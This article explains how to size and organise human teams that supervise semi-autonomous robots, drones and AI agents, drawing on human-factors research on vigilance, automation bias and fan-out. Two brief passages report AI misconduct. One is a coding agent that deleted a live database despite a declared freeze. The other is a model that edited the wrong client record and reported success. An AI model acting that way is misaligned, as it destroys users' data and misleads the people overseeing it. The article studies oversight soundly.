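# How to structure human teams that supervise semi-autonomous AI systems

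## What does supervising a system with limited authority involve?

Supervising a semi-autonomous machine means setting its goals, monitoring its work, answering its requests and taking over when it fails. Pilots do this when they fly on autopilot. So do power station operators, staff who help driverless taxis out of trouble and, more recently, programmers who let an AI system write and run code. The simplest case is one person supervising one machine. An organisation that runs many machines usually needs a team, and must decide how large the team is, who supervises which machines and who may stop them.

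A hypothetical company delivers groceries with 40 small wheeled robots, which four people supervise from a control room. Each robot plans its own route and drives along the pavements without help, but it must request a person's approval before it crosses a closed road. If nobody answers, it stays at the kerb with its lights flashing. The four people are the supervisors and the robots are the agents, a term that here covers any supervised machine, whether vehicle, robot or program.

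### Bounded autonomy

The robots have bounded autonomy, which means they may act alone within stated limits and must stop or ask outside them. A full description of that autonomy has four parts. The permitted actions include driving, steering round a parked bicycle and unlocking the lid for a customer. The limits include a service area and a top speed. The duty to ask applies in situations such as the closed road. The fallback state is a safe condition the robot can reach without help, here standing still at the kerb. Rules for road vehicles call such a state a minimal risk condition.

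*Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents in finance, puts the first three parts into a formula. Let D be the set of all actions an agent can perform. A first filter, C, removes everything the rules forbid outright, leaving a smaller set, D′. A second filter, A, keeps only the actions in D′ that the agent has authority to take in its current role and at the current level of risk. The agent may do anything in A(C(D)) without asking. Anything else in D′ needs a person's decision, and anything outside D′ stays forbidden even if a person would approve it. For the delivery robot, using an open pavement is in A(C(D)), using a closed road is in D′ but needs a supervisor's decision, and using a motorway is outside D′. The second filter depends on circumstances, so a crossing that needs no permission at eleven o'clock can need it at noon,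 when the police put up a barrier.

*Accountable partial understanding* (2026) argues that accountable people must set these limits, not the agent while it is running. They must decide in advance which actions need review and which decisions nobody may hand over to a machine, and revisit those choices as conditions change. The finance proposal likewise rules out automatic promotion. A robot that has made a thousand safe crossings must still ask for permission until a person changes the rule and records the change.

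The limits also have to hold when the agent's judgement fails. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), an article on AI in software security, describes a 2025 trial in which a coding agent deleted a live database. Its users had declared a freeze on changes, but the freeze was only an instruction, which the agent could breach. The users recovered the data from a snapshot. The vendor then began automatically separating development data from live data, made changes easier to undo, and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

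A system may have to ask a person before it acts when it is in doubt, as well as when the action is dangerous. Sohail and Haider (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, tested a language model that handled a company's client records, once with a layer of checks around it and once with most of those checks switched off. In one trial the user asked for a change to "John's" phone number, and there were three Johns in the records. With the checks on, the system listed all three and waited for the user to choose. With most of them off, the model changed the wrong record and reported success. A rule about permissions alone could not have caught this mistake, because the user had permission to edit all three records. Over 25 trials, the system with the checks on completed 23 tasks and did nothing unsafe, while the one with most of them off completed 17 and twice altered the wrong client's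 data. The study was small, and Sohail and Haider were testing their own product.

People use the phrase "bounded autonomy" loosely. In Sohail and Haider's design, the model only proposes actions and the company's own software executes them, whereas *Builder, Defender, Breaker* uses the phrase for an agent that acts by itself while a person watches. NHIMG, a trade site on the security of machine accounts, notes that some vendors mean a product feature and others a way of running an organisation. *Bounded Autonomy*, from the IT company Synoptek, compares the idea to highway guardrails, which leaves out the duty to ask. A buyer who sees the phrase in a brochure would do well to look for the four parts.

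The idea is older than the current products. Engineers of driverless cars speak of an operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which they designed the car to drive itself. Roboticists speak of adjustable autonomy when a person can change how much a machine does alone while it is running, and an early AAAI workshop, *Supervisory Control of Learning and Adaptive Systems*, included a paper on the subject. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) states outright a view that both terms share, that designers choose how far an agent works without its user. A very capable agent can therefore have much less autonomy than a simple one that runs unattended in the background.

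### Supervisory control

In the 1960s, the engineer Thomas Sheridan and a colleague began to describe the human role as supervisory control. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, define it strictly as one or more people setting the starting conditions for a computer, adjusting it from time to time and receiving information from it, while the computer closes the control loop by repeatedly measuring and correcting. The delivery robot's computer does this many times a second to keep its distance from the kerb. The supervisor chooses the destination but does not steer.

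Sheridan took the term from the supervision of human staff. A manager gives a general directive, and the staff turn it into detailed actions and report back in summary. Summaries leave things out. Sheridan and Hennessy point out that the supervisor of a complex system cannot be aware of everything happening at once, and might not be able to take it all in even with access to every fact. They wanted the machine to supply exactly the information each decision requires, in the most understandable form, and to draw attention to failures.

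Sheridan divides the supervisor's work into a cycle of five functions. The second is "instructing" in the 1984 account and "teaching" in a later one, which *Human Supervisory Control of Automation* summarises.

1. **Plan**: decide what the machine should do and when it should stop. Before the morning shift, the robot supervisors choose which districts to serve in heavy rain.
2. **Teach**: put the plan into a form that the computer can follow. They enter the districts, a lower top speed and the day's list of closed roads.
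3. **Monitor**: watch the automatic operation to see whether it is satisfactory, and make small adjustments.
4. **Intervene**: break into the automatic loop to end a task, start another or deal with an emergency. A supervisor takes the controls of a robot that has wedged itself between two bins.
5. **Learn**: draw on experience to plan better. After three bad Thursdays somebody notices the street market and takes that street off the Thursday routes.

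These functions run at different speeds. Supervisors move between monitoring and adjusting within moments, but new instructions follow an intervention after a longer delay, and lessons take longer still to reach the next plan. A staffing plan that counts only hours at a screen therefore misses some of the work.

Supervision also takes more attention when a person has to control the machine at a lower level. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007), in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, describe the control of a drone as three nested loops. The innermost keeps the aircraft in stable flight, the next steers it along its route, and the outermost manages the mission. If an inner loop fails, the outer ones fail too, so the operator has to attend to the inner loops first. Flying by hand leaves little attention for the mission. Similarly, a control room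 supervisor who only approves crossings can attend to many robots in turn, but one who has to steer a robot out from between two bins can attend only to that robot until it is clear. Fan-out, the number of agents one person can supervise at acceptable performance, depends heavily on how often the person has to take direct control.

### Levels of automation, and the difference between approval and veto

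Sheridan's scale of levels of automation ranks the ways a human and a machine can share a decision, from manual control to full automation. *Automation as alien* (Sheridan, 2014) gives a version for pilots and air traffic controllers. At level 1, the computer offers no help. At level 4, it recommends one course of action. At level 5, it carries out its recommendation if the human approves, and at level 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. From level 7 upwards, it acts first, and at level 9, it ignores the human.

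A single number can be misleading because a machine may do one part of a job alone and leave most of another part to a person. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) rate automation separately for four kinds of function: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. At a closed road, the delivery robot is highly automated in all of these except choosing the action, which a person does. Its cameras record the barrier, its software classifies the road as closed, and after approval it drives across by itself. The level of automation can also change. Sheridan calls automation adaptable when a person changes the setting, and adaptive when the machine changes its own behaviour in response to something it measures, such as traffic density.

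For a team, the step from level 5 to level 6 matters most. Drone researchers call level 5 management by consent and level 6 management by exception, and the two differ in what happens when nobody responds. Under consent, a robot waits at the kerb until someone approves its request to cross, so groceries arrive late when the team is overloaded. Under exception, a robot announces that it will cross and goes ahead unless somebody stops it in time, so an overloaded team leaves some crossings unsupervised.

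Cummings and colleagues give the example of the US Army's Patriot missile system, which worked by exception during the Iraq war and shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. The crews had about 15 seconds to veto an engagement. The displays were also confusing and often wrong, and the crews lacked training on a very complex system. The research that Cummings and colleagues review is mixed on whether consent works better. In experiments with up to four drones, consent gave better performance and better awareness than exception. In others, performance under consent fell sharply as the workload grew, and exception helped people to schedule the tasks of several drones. Consent suits a small number of weighty decisions, but four people supervising 40 robots in a city full of roadworks could receive more requests than they can handle.

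*Builder, Defender, Breaker* makes its main distinction at the same point. A person who approves each action is "in the loop", and one who supervises an agent within a set of actions authorised beforehand, with the power to veto or halt, is "on the loop". The article attributes most disputes about human oversight to confusion between the two. It also adds a condition that the older scale lacks, which is that the authorised actions should be reversible within a time the organisation can tolerate. This is a design argument, not an experimental result, but it fits the robots well, since a robot can drive back after a wrong turn but can't undo the harm of rolling over a fire hose.

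### Situation awareness

Supervisors need to know what is going on to use a veto well. Human-factors researchers call this knowledge "situation awareness". Mica Endsley, who first formally defined the term in 1988, divides it into three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. Suppose robot 17 stops. Its supervisor perceives the stop, a barrier and a battery at 20 per cent. She understands that fire engines are behind the barrier and that the street will not reopen soon. She projects that six more robots on the same route will reach the barrier within ten minutes, and that robot 17 will run out of charge if it waits. A colleague who reads the same screen but reaches only the first level might leave the robot where it is. Automation tends to make the higher levels harder to reach, because people who only watch a process are less engaged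 with it.

Team situation awareness is the degree to which each member has the awareness their own duties require. While the street burns, the supervisor who redirects the robots needs to know which roads are closed and for how long, but the one who answers customers needs to know only the length of the delay. If the fire brigade phones to close a second street and whoever takes the call does not tell the colleague who is approving crossings, the team lacks awareness, because the person whose duty depends on that fact does not have it. Stout, Cannon-Bowers and Salas, who studied training for the US Navy, explain team awareness through shared mental models, which are members' similar understandings of the task, the equipment and one another's jobs. Someone who knows what a colleague is deciding can guess which news that colleague needs.

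A fully staffed control room is therefore weak evidence of supervision. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, make this point about AI agents in military headquarters. Agents that are opaque, change with use and pass work to other agents are harder for a person to understand and leave less time to intervene.

### Design decisions for the control room

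Before the first shift, the company with the 40 robots has to decide how many supervisors it needs, how to divide the work among them, and whether a second person should check their decisions. Four supervisors would average ten robots each, but one burst water main could lead to a dozen requests in a minute. Each supervisor could keep the same ten robots, all four could take requests from a shared queue, or one could handle every closed road and another every breakdown. Having a second person check each crossing before the robot moves might catch errors, but it might also make the first person less careful, and it would occupy much of a small team.

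The company must also decide who may approve a crossing, who may halt the whole fleet and whether one supervisor can overrule another, though in some industries the law already settles part of this. It needs rules for escalation, which means passing a case from an agent to a person, or from one person to another with more authority or skill. These rules cover how sure a robot must be that a road is open before it crosses without asking, and how long a supervisor should struggle with a case before calling the shift leader. The company must choose what information each screen shows, what goes into the log and what the night shift tells the morning shift. It must train people to steer a robot by hand and keep them in practice, even though they may need the skill only once a month.

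These choices affect one another. If the company lets robots cross quiet closed roads unless somebody objects, four supervisors may have time for 60 robots, but each supervisor will then need a display that makes a bad crossing obvious within seconds and the authority to stop it without asking anyone.

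## Why do capable supervisors miss failures?

A display that makes a bad crossing obvious helps supervisors only if they are looking at it, are willing to doubt the robot and still know how to take over. Competent, motivated people often fail to meet one of these conditions. Most of the evidence comes from military watchkeeping, aviation, medicine and process plants, or from laboratory simulations of them.

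### Rare signals and falling vigilance

In the 1940s, the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why people on watch missed signals. He had volunteers watch a clock-like dial and report the occasional double step of its hand. Their accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

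Mackworth also tried several remedies, according to *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research. A half-hour break, a telephone call in the middle of the watch, or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. In a 1958 experiment by the psychologist Jenkins, 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced the decline.

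Researchers still disagree about its cause. Signal detection theory separates two possibilities. One is a loss of sensitivity, d′, which measures how well a person can tell a signal from its background. It is calculated as d′ = (μₛ − μₙ)/σ, where μₛ and μₙ are the average impressions produced by signals and non-signals, and σ is the spread of each. The other is a stricter criterion, meaning the person needs a stronger impression before reporting anything. A supervisor with a stricter criterion can still tell a wedged robot from a waiting one, but she is more hesitant to report a problem, so she catches fewer failures and raises fewer false alarms.

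Experiments support two explanations for why people miss more signals the longer they watch. They may become less sensitive to the signals or more reluctant to report them. Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people a row of six disks every two seconds and asked them to report any row with one slightly larger disk. Sensitivity held steady over time, but people grew more reluctant to report, especially when targets were rare. An earlier experiment with a moving clock hand found a loss of sensitivity. *The vigilance decrement* adds a simpler possibility, that people stop looking for a while because they are daydreaming or have glanced away. Whoever runs a control room needs to know which of these is happening, since a sharper display may help someone whose sensitivity has dropped but won't help someone who isn't looking at it.

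### Complacency with reliable automation

Supervisors usually have other work to do while they monitor a machine. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave 40 people a simple flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. People steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some people, at either a low or a high level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at catching its misses than people with the alternating one, which Parasuraman and colleagues called complacency. But when monitoring was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently, whatever the routine's reliability.

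That last result gives some support to the objection that "complacency" is an unfair name for a sensible use of attention. A person with three tasks has to limit the attention she gives to each. Suppose that a check means neglecting other work worth c, that the machine has failed with probability p, and that catching the failure prevents a loss of L. Checking is worthwhile only if pL is greater than c, and p gets smaller as the machine improves. A supervisor who checked often enough to catch every failure might be doing the rest of her job badly.

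The objection is a good reason not to blame the supervisor, but it doesn't make her a reliable safeguard. She has to estimate p from experience, and she can learn little about a once-a-year failure from three months without one. She may also underestimate L if the harm falls on a pedestrian rather than her. With AI agents, the estimate can also go out of date. Richard and colleagues point out that people can learn how far to rely on a system only if it has a defined baseline of performance, which is hard to establish for an agent that changes with use.

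### Automation bias

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. This bias can lead to errors of omission, in which a person overlooks a problem because the machine did not flag it, and errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice. For example, a supervisor makes an error of commission if a robot reports that a road is open and she approves the crossing, even though the camera image beside the message shows a barrier.

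Errors of commission, in which a person follows a machine's wrong advice, are hard to measure because the person might have reached the wrong answer without it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, describes a stricter test that counts only the cases where someone first judges correctly and then switches to the machine's wrong answer. It also cites a meta-analysis of clinical decision aids, in which wrong advice raised the likelihood of a wrong judgement by 26 per cent. If clinicians working alone got 20 cases in 100 wrong, wrong advice would raise that to about 25. Researchers have mostly linked this automation bias to multitasking, but it also appears when people have a single task, perhaps because the machine's output is laborious to check. Findings on the effect of time pressure are mixed.

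People who know the work and care about the result seem to resist automation bias better. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found it in nine studies but not in four others. Five of the nine recruited online crowd workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias tested experts on tasks from their own field, and the studies that did find bias among such experts found much weaker evidence of it. This is encouraging for a company with trained supervisors, although an expert approving her two-hundredth crossing of the day may not have much more incentive to check than a crowd worker.

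### Bainbridge's ironies

A supervisor who notices a failure may then have to take over, and Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation removes the practice that a takeover requires. Her argument, mainly about process plants, begins with a designer who considers human operators unreliable and automates everything possible. The operators are left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, including emergencies.

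Operators need manual skill in an emergency, but that skill fades without use. Experienced operators bring a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while beginners make it swing back and forth around the target. A former expert who has spent a long time monitoring may perform like a beginner. She will also find it hard to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from her own clumsy correction.

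Supervisors need to understand the process they oversee, and people recall best what they use often. They learn how a plant behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing the result, and classroom teaching can't replace that experience. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that later operators would never acquire those skills.

Even a skilled and knowledgeable operator needs to know what the plant is currently doing. Manual operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to intervene within seconds must act on very little information. The process is probably also behaving abnormally, so she needs more skill than usual even though she has less of it then.

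Bainbridge argues that it is not enough to have the operator watch and call an expert when something goes wrong, because the expert will be out of practice too and nobody can watch a quiet display effectively for more than about half an hour. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Having the operator keep a log doesn't solve the problem, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. A delivery robot with a dragging wheel might steer against the pull and look normal until it can no longer stay on course.

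Companies automate decisions because a computer decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so a supervisor cannot verify each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the outcome looks acceptable. Bainbridge calls this an impossible task. She also notes the irony that the most successful systems, which seldom need intervention, may need the most investment in training their supervisors.

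Bainbridge's paper argues from scattered studies and observation, not an experiment, and its argument is stronger for some machines than for others. She recommends automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap. Unlike an aircraft in flight, a delivery robot can stop at the kerb and give its supervisor time to look around.

### Out of the loop

People can lose track of a situation within a single session, long before their skills fade. In a 1995 experiment by Endsley and Kiris, people navigated with help from an expert system, a program that reproduces a specialist's decisions, and kept varying amounts of control. Then the system failed and they had to decide alone. Lower situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, a difficulty known as the out-of-the-loop performance problem. People who had kept more control lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris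 thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing, since following a recommendation takes less thought than working out an answer. Navigation was the only task, so competing work cannot explain this result, though it may explain complacency.

In 2014, Linda Onnasch and three colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A higher degree meant the machine did more of a given function or took over later functions, such as choosing an action as well as analysing information. Few of the experiments had reported effect sizes, so Onnasch's team ranked the conditions within each one and calculated Kendall's τ, which is +1 if an outcome always rises with automation, −1 if it always falls and 0 if there is no consistent direction.

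| Outcome | Experiments with data | Average τ as automation increased |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed and the person took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation improved routine performance and tended to make the work feel easier, but people recovered less well when the automation failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The results for workload and awareness were weaker than those for routine performance, and some experiments found the opposite.

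Performance after a failure became much worse when the machine went from analysing information to choosing the action. Among the six experiments that crossed this boundary, τ was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. Not all six measured recovery, so the second figure rests on very little data. Still, it suggests that the choice between consent and exception affects more than what happens when nobody answers. A supervisor who decides whether a robot should cross has to look at the street, and will know more about it if the robot gets stuck. Onnasch's team found no safe middle setting, and recommended keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever recovery from failure is a serious concern.

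Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) reproduced part of the pattern in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, an experiment in which 204 students managed simulated air traffic. For half of them, the software highlighted aircraft on converging paths at the same height. For the others, it resolved conflicts itself. Both versions missed six of 30 conflicts. Students using the more automated version took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the missed conflicts, but resolved about as many of them.

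In the same experiment, participants were 1.75 times less likely to resolve a missed conflict for each point their workload rose above their own average on a ten-point scale. They were 1.36 times more likely to resolve one for each point their trust in the automation rose. These results complicate the idea that people miss failures because they have too little to do or trust the machine too much. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that trust may partly reflect a better sense of when the automation will fail, although an earlier experiment of theirs linked rising trust to slower recovery.

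Giving people both highlighting and a more automated aid may reduce the harm from a failure, but only in some cases. In *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025), highlighting helped people when only the more automated aid failed. When both failed, people did worse, apparently because they had come to rely on the highlighting to direct their attention. A backup display could mislead a supervisor in this way if it uses the same faulty map as the robot.

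### Do professionals show the same pattern?

Most of the experiments in the 2014 analysis used students. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) studied licensed nuclear crews in a full-scale simulator. Situation awareness rose with automation, and the expected effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear. Jamieson and Skraaning had argued in an earlier paper that complex systems are fundamentally different from simple ones, so results from simple tasks may not apply to complex ones.

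Members of the 2014 team disputed that reading of the nuclear results in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues). They objected that the automated procedure system never failed. The failure was in a plant valve, and a working automated aid could well help a crew deal with that. The study didn't measure routine performance, and its awareness test covered which readings were important, not their current values. With eight crews in each condition, the study could also have missed a real difference. The operators themselves reported more out-of-the-loop problems as automation increased.

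Jamieson and Skraaning have since replied that a null result is still informative and that they suspect the effect is trivially small outside the laboratory. They also argue that researchers define automation failure too narrowly. In several airline accidents, the automation worked as designed but received false readings from a sensor. The nuclear study does not disprove the lumberjack effect, but a company cannot learn from experiments on students how large the effect will be among its own staff. Wickens and colleagues themselves regard the effect's application to real workplaces as an open question.

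Studies of driving are mixed too. Some found a less suitable workload under partial automation, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving, according to *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025). The link between situation awareness and performance has broader support. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association, but this does not establish that losing awareness causes poor performance.

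Laboratory studies may also make failures look easier to catch than they are. The students in the air traffic experiment saw six failures in an hour and a half. People often miss the first failure and do better on later ones, but for a supervisor whose robots fail once a month, nearly every failure is something like a first.

### What the team has to provide

A shift leader cannot solve these problems by asking people to be more careful, which did not help Mackworth's volunteers. Bainbridge warns that planting fake failures to keep operators alert would make them stop trusting the system. She also cites a study in which computer help made overall performance worse, because the operator still made every decision and had to check the computer as well.

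Changing how the work is organised can help more. The grocery company could relieve whoever is watching the screens within half an hour, and give the customer calls to someone else during that time. It could also let supervisors choose some routes themselves so that they stay familiar with the streets. Each of these measures takes staff time. If one of the four supervisors is always on a break, the other three have more than 13 robots each. Adding a second person to watch the same screen takes even more staff time, and may achieve little if both people trust the robot or each leaves the checking to the other.

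## How many agents can one person supervise?

The number of robots one person can supervise, called fan-out, depends on how often each robot needs attention and how long it keeps the supervisor busy. Olsen and Goodrich turned those two quantities into a formula in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003). Researchers still start from this formula, although it leaves out the time robots spend waiting for help.

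### The fan-out formula

Neglect time, NT, is how long a supervisor can leave a robot alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time, IT, is how long she then needs to bring it back. One robot therefore takes up this share of her time, which Olsen and Goodrich call robot attention demand:

RAD = IT / (IT + NT)

A robot that runs for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help takes up a tenth of her time, so she can supervise ten of them. Fan-out is the attention demand turned upside down:

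FO = 1 / RAD = (IT + NT) / IT = NT/IT + 1

The 1 at the end stands for the robot she is helping now. While that robot runs alone for the next nine minutes, she has time to help nine others.

A company can raise fan-out by lengthening neglect time or shortening interaction time, but a change that improves one can worsen the other. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that accepts instructions written in formal logic. It might work alone for hours, but if the instructions take long enough to write, it needs more attention than a simpler robot. Slowing a robot down also lengthens its neglect time, because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle, but the robot gets less work done.

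Neglect time also varies with the machine's surroundings and its supervisor. It gets shorter where there are more obstacles, so the same delivery robot has a higher fan-out in a quiet suburb than beside a street market. It is also shorter when the supervisor distrusts the robot, because they step in sooner.

### Robots that have to wait

The formula works only if requests never overlap, the supervisor is never idle while a robot needs her, and she always turns to the right one. Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, point out that these assumptions cannot hold. People solve complex problems one at a time, so requests form a queue. They give a corrected formula, which Cummings and colleagues had proposed earlier:

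FO = NT / (IT + ΣWTQ + ΣWTSA) + 1

WTQ is the time a robot waits in the queue while the supervisor is busy with another. WTSA is the time it waits because she has lost situation awareness and not noticed that it needs her. Σ sums all the waits of each kind. A robot may also stand idle while she works on its problem, but interaction time already includes that.

Suppose the robots are the same as before, but each interaction also involves half a minute of waiting. Fan-out is then 9/1.5 + 1 = 7, so the supervisor can handle three fewer robots.

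The correction is rough. It counts a robot's time in the queue as supervisor time, although the supervisor is busy with another robot then and the formula has already counted that work. It therefore tends to underestimate how many robots she can supervise. It also requires the waiting time as an input, which itself depends on how many robots she has. A model of the queue can provide an estimate.

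### Utilisation and queues

Utilisation is the share of a supervisor's time spent handling requests from agents. It equals the number of requests per minute multiplied by the average number of minutes each takes to answer. Ten agents that each send one request every ten minutes produce one request a minute. If each takes 45 seconds to answer on average, utilisation is 75 per cent.

A supervisor with a quarter of her time free might seem to have plenty in reserve. But requests arrive irregularly, and some come while she is still dealing with the last one. The simplest queue model has a single server, requests that arrive at random and answers of randomly varying length. Its mean wait is

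W = S × ρ / (1 − ρ)

where ρ is utilisation and S is the average time per answer. Here that is 45 seconds × 0.75/0.25, or 2.25 minutes. Adding the answer itself, a robot stands still for three minutes each time it asks.

In this model, requests arrive at the same rate however many robots are already waiting. That is reasonable for a supervisor who answers requests from a large fleet. If she has her own small group, requests slow down as more robots wait, because a waiting robot makes no new ones, so the queue is shorter. The last column below gives the wait in that case, for robots that run for an average of ten minutes between getting an answer and making their next request.

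| Robots | Utilisation, steady stream | Mean wait, steady stream | Mean wait, own group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60% | 1.1 minutes | 34 seconds |
| 10 | 75% | 2.25 minutes | 51 seconds |
| 12 | 90% | 6.75 minutes | 75 seconds |
| 13 | 97.5% | 29 minutes | 90 seconds |
| 14 | 105% | grows without limit | 107 seconds |

For a robot that asks for help once every ten minutes and needs 45 seconds of attention, the original fan-out formula gives 13 robots per supervisor. If requests came in a steady stream, 13 robots would each wait about half an hour for help. In the supervisor's own group, they would wait a minute and a half, and more than two of the 13 would be stationary at any moment. A supervisor can therefore cover for a colleague's break, but deliveries will be slower and there will be almost no time to look at robots that haven't asked for help.

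Both versions of the model assume that the robots ask for help independently of one another. Suppose instead that ten robots reach the same fire engine together once an hour and ask nothing the rest of the time. They create seven and a half minutes of work, so utilisation over the hour is only 12.5 per cent. Judged by that average, the supervisor seems to have far too little to do, but the last robot in the queue waits six and three-quarter minutes.

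Another assumption in the models is that a robot can wait for its supervisor. A delivery robot can wait safely at the kerb. But if a supervisor has only 15 seconds to veto an action, she cannot leave a second veto in a queue for 45 seconds. The number of agents she can supervise then depends on how many decisions may fall due at the same time, even if she is idle for most of the shift.

### What experiments have found

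*Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007) tested the formulas on 12 people. Each person had eight minutes to carry objects out of a maze using two, four, six or eight simulated robots, and any robots still inside when time ran out were destroyed. To pick up an object, the person had to find a city on a map, which stood in for examining a camera image.

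People collected more objects as the number of robots rose to six, but no more with eight than with six. They also lost more robots with six or eight than with two or four, so the best number was between four and six, depending on how much an object was worth compared with a robot. As the number of robots grew, people became worse at choosing which one to help next.

None of the four prediction methods that Crandall and Cummings tried consistently found this range. The original formula gave higher estimates when the researchers measured people with more robots. People with two robots used their spare time to change the robots' routes, which shortened the neglect time. With eight, they left the robots alone for longer. A company that times its supervisors on two robots and puts the result into the formula may therefore underestimate how many robots they can supervise. The version that includes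 waiting time gave steadier estimates, but they were too low.

Olsen and Wood introduced another method in *Fan-out*. It gives a person more robots than she can use and counts how many are active on average. The estimate was reasonable, about four, when people had eight robots, but the method failed when they had fewer. It also counts a robot as active whether or not it is doing anything useful.

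In studies of drones, the number that one person could supervise depended heavily on how much the machines did for themselves. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, by Cummings and colleagues, compares the largest number of vehicles that one person controlled effectively in earlier simulations, all of which automated the basic task of keeping the aircraft flying. People who still had to navigate and manage the mission themselves could handle one drone, and an autopilot for navigation or automatic alerts raised that to two. With more help in navigation, and software that proposed actions for a person to approve, the number was four or five. It reached eight to 12 only when the machines did most or all of the navigation, or acted unless somebody objected.

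The highest figure, 12, was for Tomahawk cruise missiles, which fly fast and do not return, so a person has little to do beyond choosing targets. Cummings and colleagues warn against treating these numbers as fixed limits. They had to judge each study's level of automation afterwards, and most of the studies relied on expert observers to decide whether performance was acceptable.

The best number of agents to supervise can also be lower than the maximum. In one of the combat drone studies in that review, researchers added up the cost of fuel, missed targets and delays. Total cost was lowest with two to four drones, and performance became significantly worse beyond about five. The cost of waiting began to outweigh the benefit of another drone before the supervisor reached her limit.

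Ground robots that need more guidance can overload a supervisor in smaller numbers than cruise missiles. In *Human Teams for Large Scale Multirobot Control*, Lee, Chien and colleagues (2009) report that people using 12 simulated robots to search for disaster victims were at or over their limits. These operators had to steer each robot by setting points for it to drive to.

Three ships can be too many for one person to supervise. In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024) tested people in simulated situations where they had to intervene. Performance fell when they supervised three vessels, when they had little time to act and when they had no decision support software. Experienced navigators did no better overall than video game players. Longer monitoring affected people's boredom but had only minor effects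 on their performance, less than the vigilance experiments would suggest.

At the other extreme, one person has commanded more than 100 vehicles. *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, from Mobility Engineering Technology, describes a project of DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which teams sent drones and ground robots into mock city streets. The commander chose a "play", as in American football, and the vehicles worked out how to carry it out, so she did not direct them one by one.

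Commanders rated their own workload every ten minutes, and in the final exercise a system also estimated it automatically from body sensors. The estimates often reached the overload range, but only for a few minutes at a time, and the commanders completed their missions. In one mission segment, the longest overload lasted three minutes and 35 seconds, and 95 per cent of the estimates were in the normal range.

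The DARPA result is consistent with the limit of 12 search robots. A commander who gives one instruction to 30 vehicles has one task, not 30, so the number of vehicles is a poor measure of her workload. The project also tested something different from the other studies. It showed that a trained commander can run such a mission without lasting overload, but a low workload doesn't mean she would notice one faulty drone among 100.

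Most of these experiments used fleets in which all the agents were of one type. In a mixed fleet, the supervisor has to recall how each type works whenever she switches to it. She must also decide whether to take requests in order of arrival or by importance. Nehme and Cummings simulated mixed fleets and found that the effect of mixing on performance depended heavily on how busy the supervisor was. Some mixtures that gave her less to do improved performance, but only when she divided her attention in certain ways.

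### Ratios in commercial service

Driverless taxi companies operate with far more vehicles per person than laboratory studies did. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide on 17 February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per assistant.

The assistants answer requests, and no one monitors a particular vehicle continuously. The ratio of 43 cars to each assistant is only a rough guide to workload, because the 70 assistants include a specialist team that deals with collisions and the emergency services, and the fleet presumably includes some cars that are charging or parked. Waymo's weekly totals give a better idea of the load. Its cars provided over 400,000 rides and drove over four million miles a week, or about 34 rides and 340 miles for each hour that an assistant was on duty.

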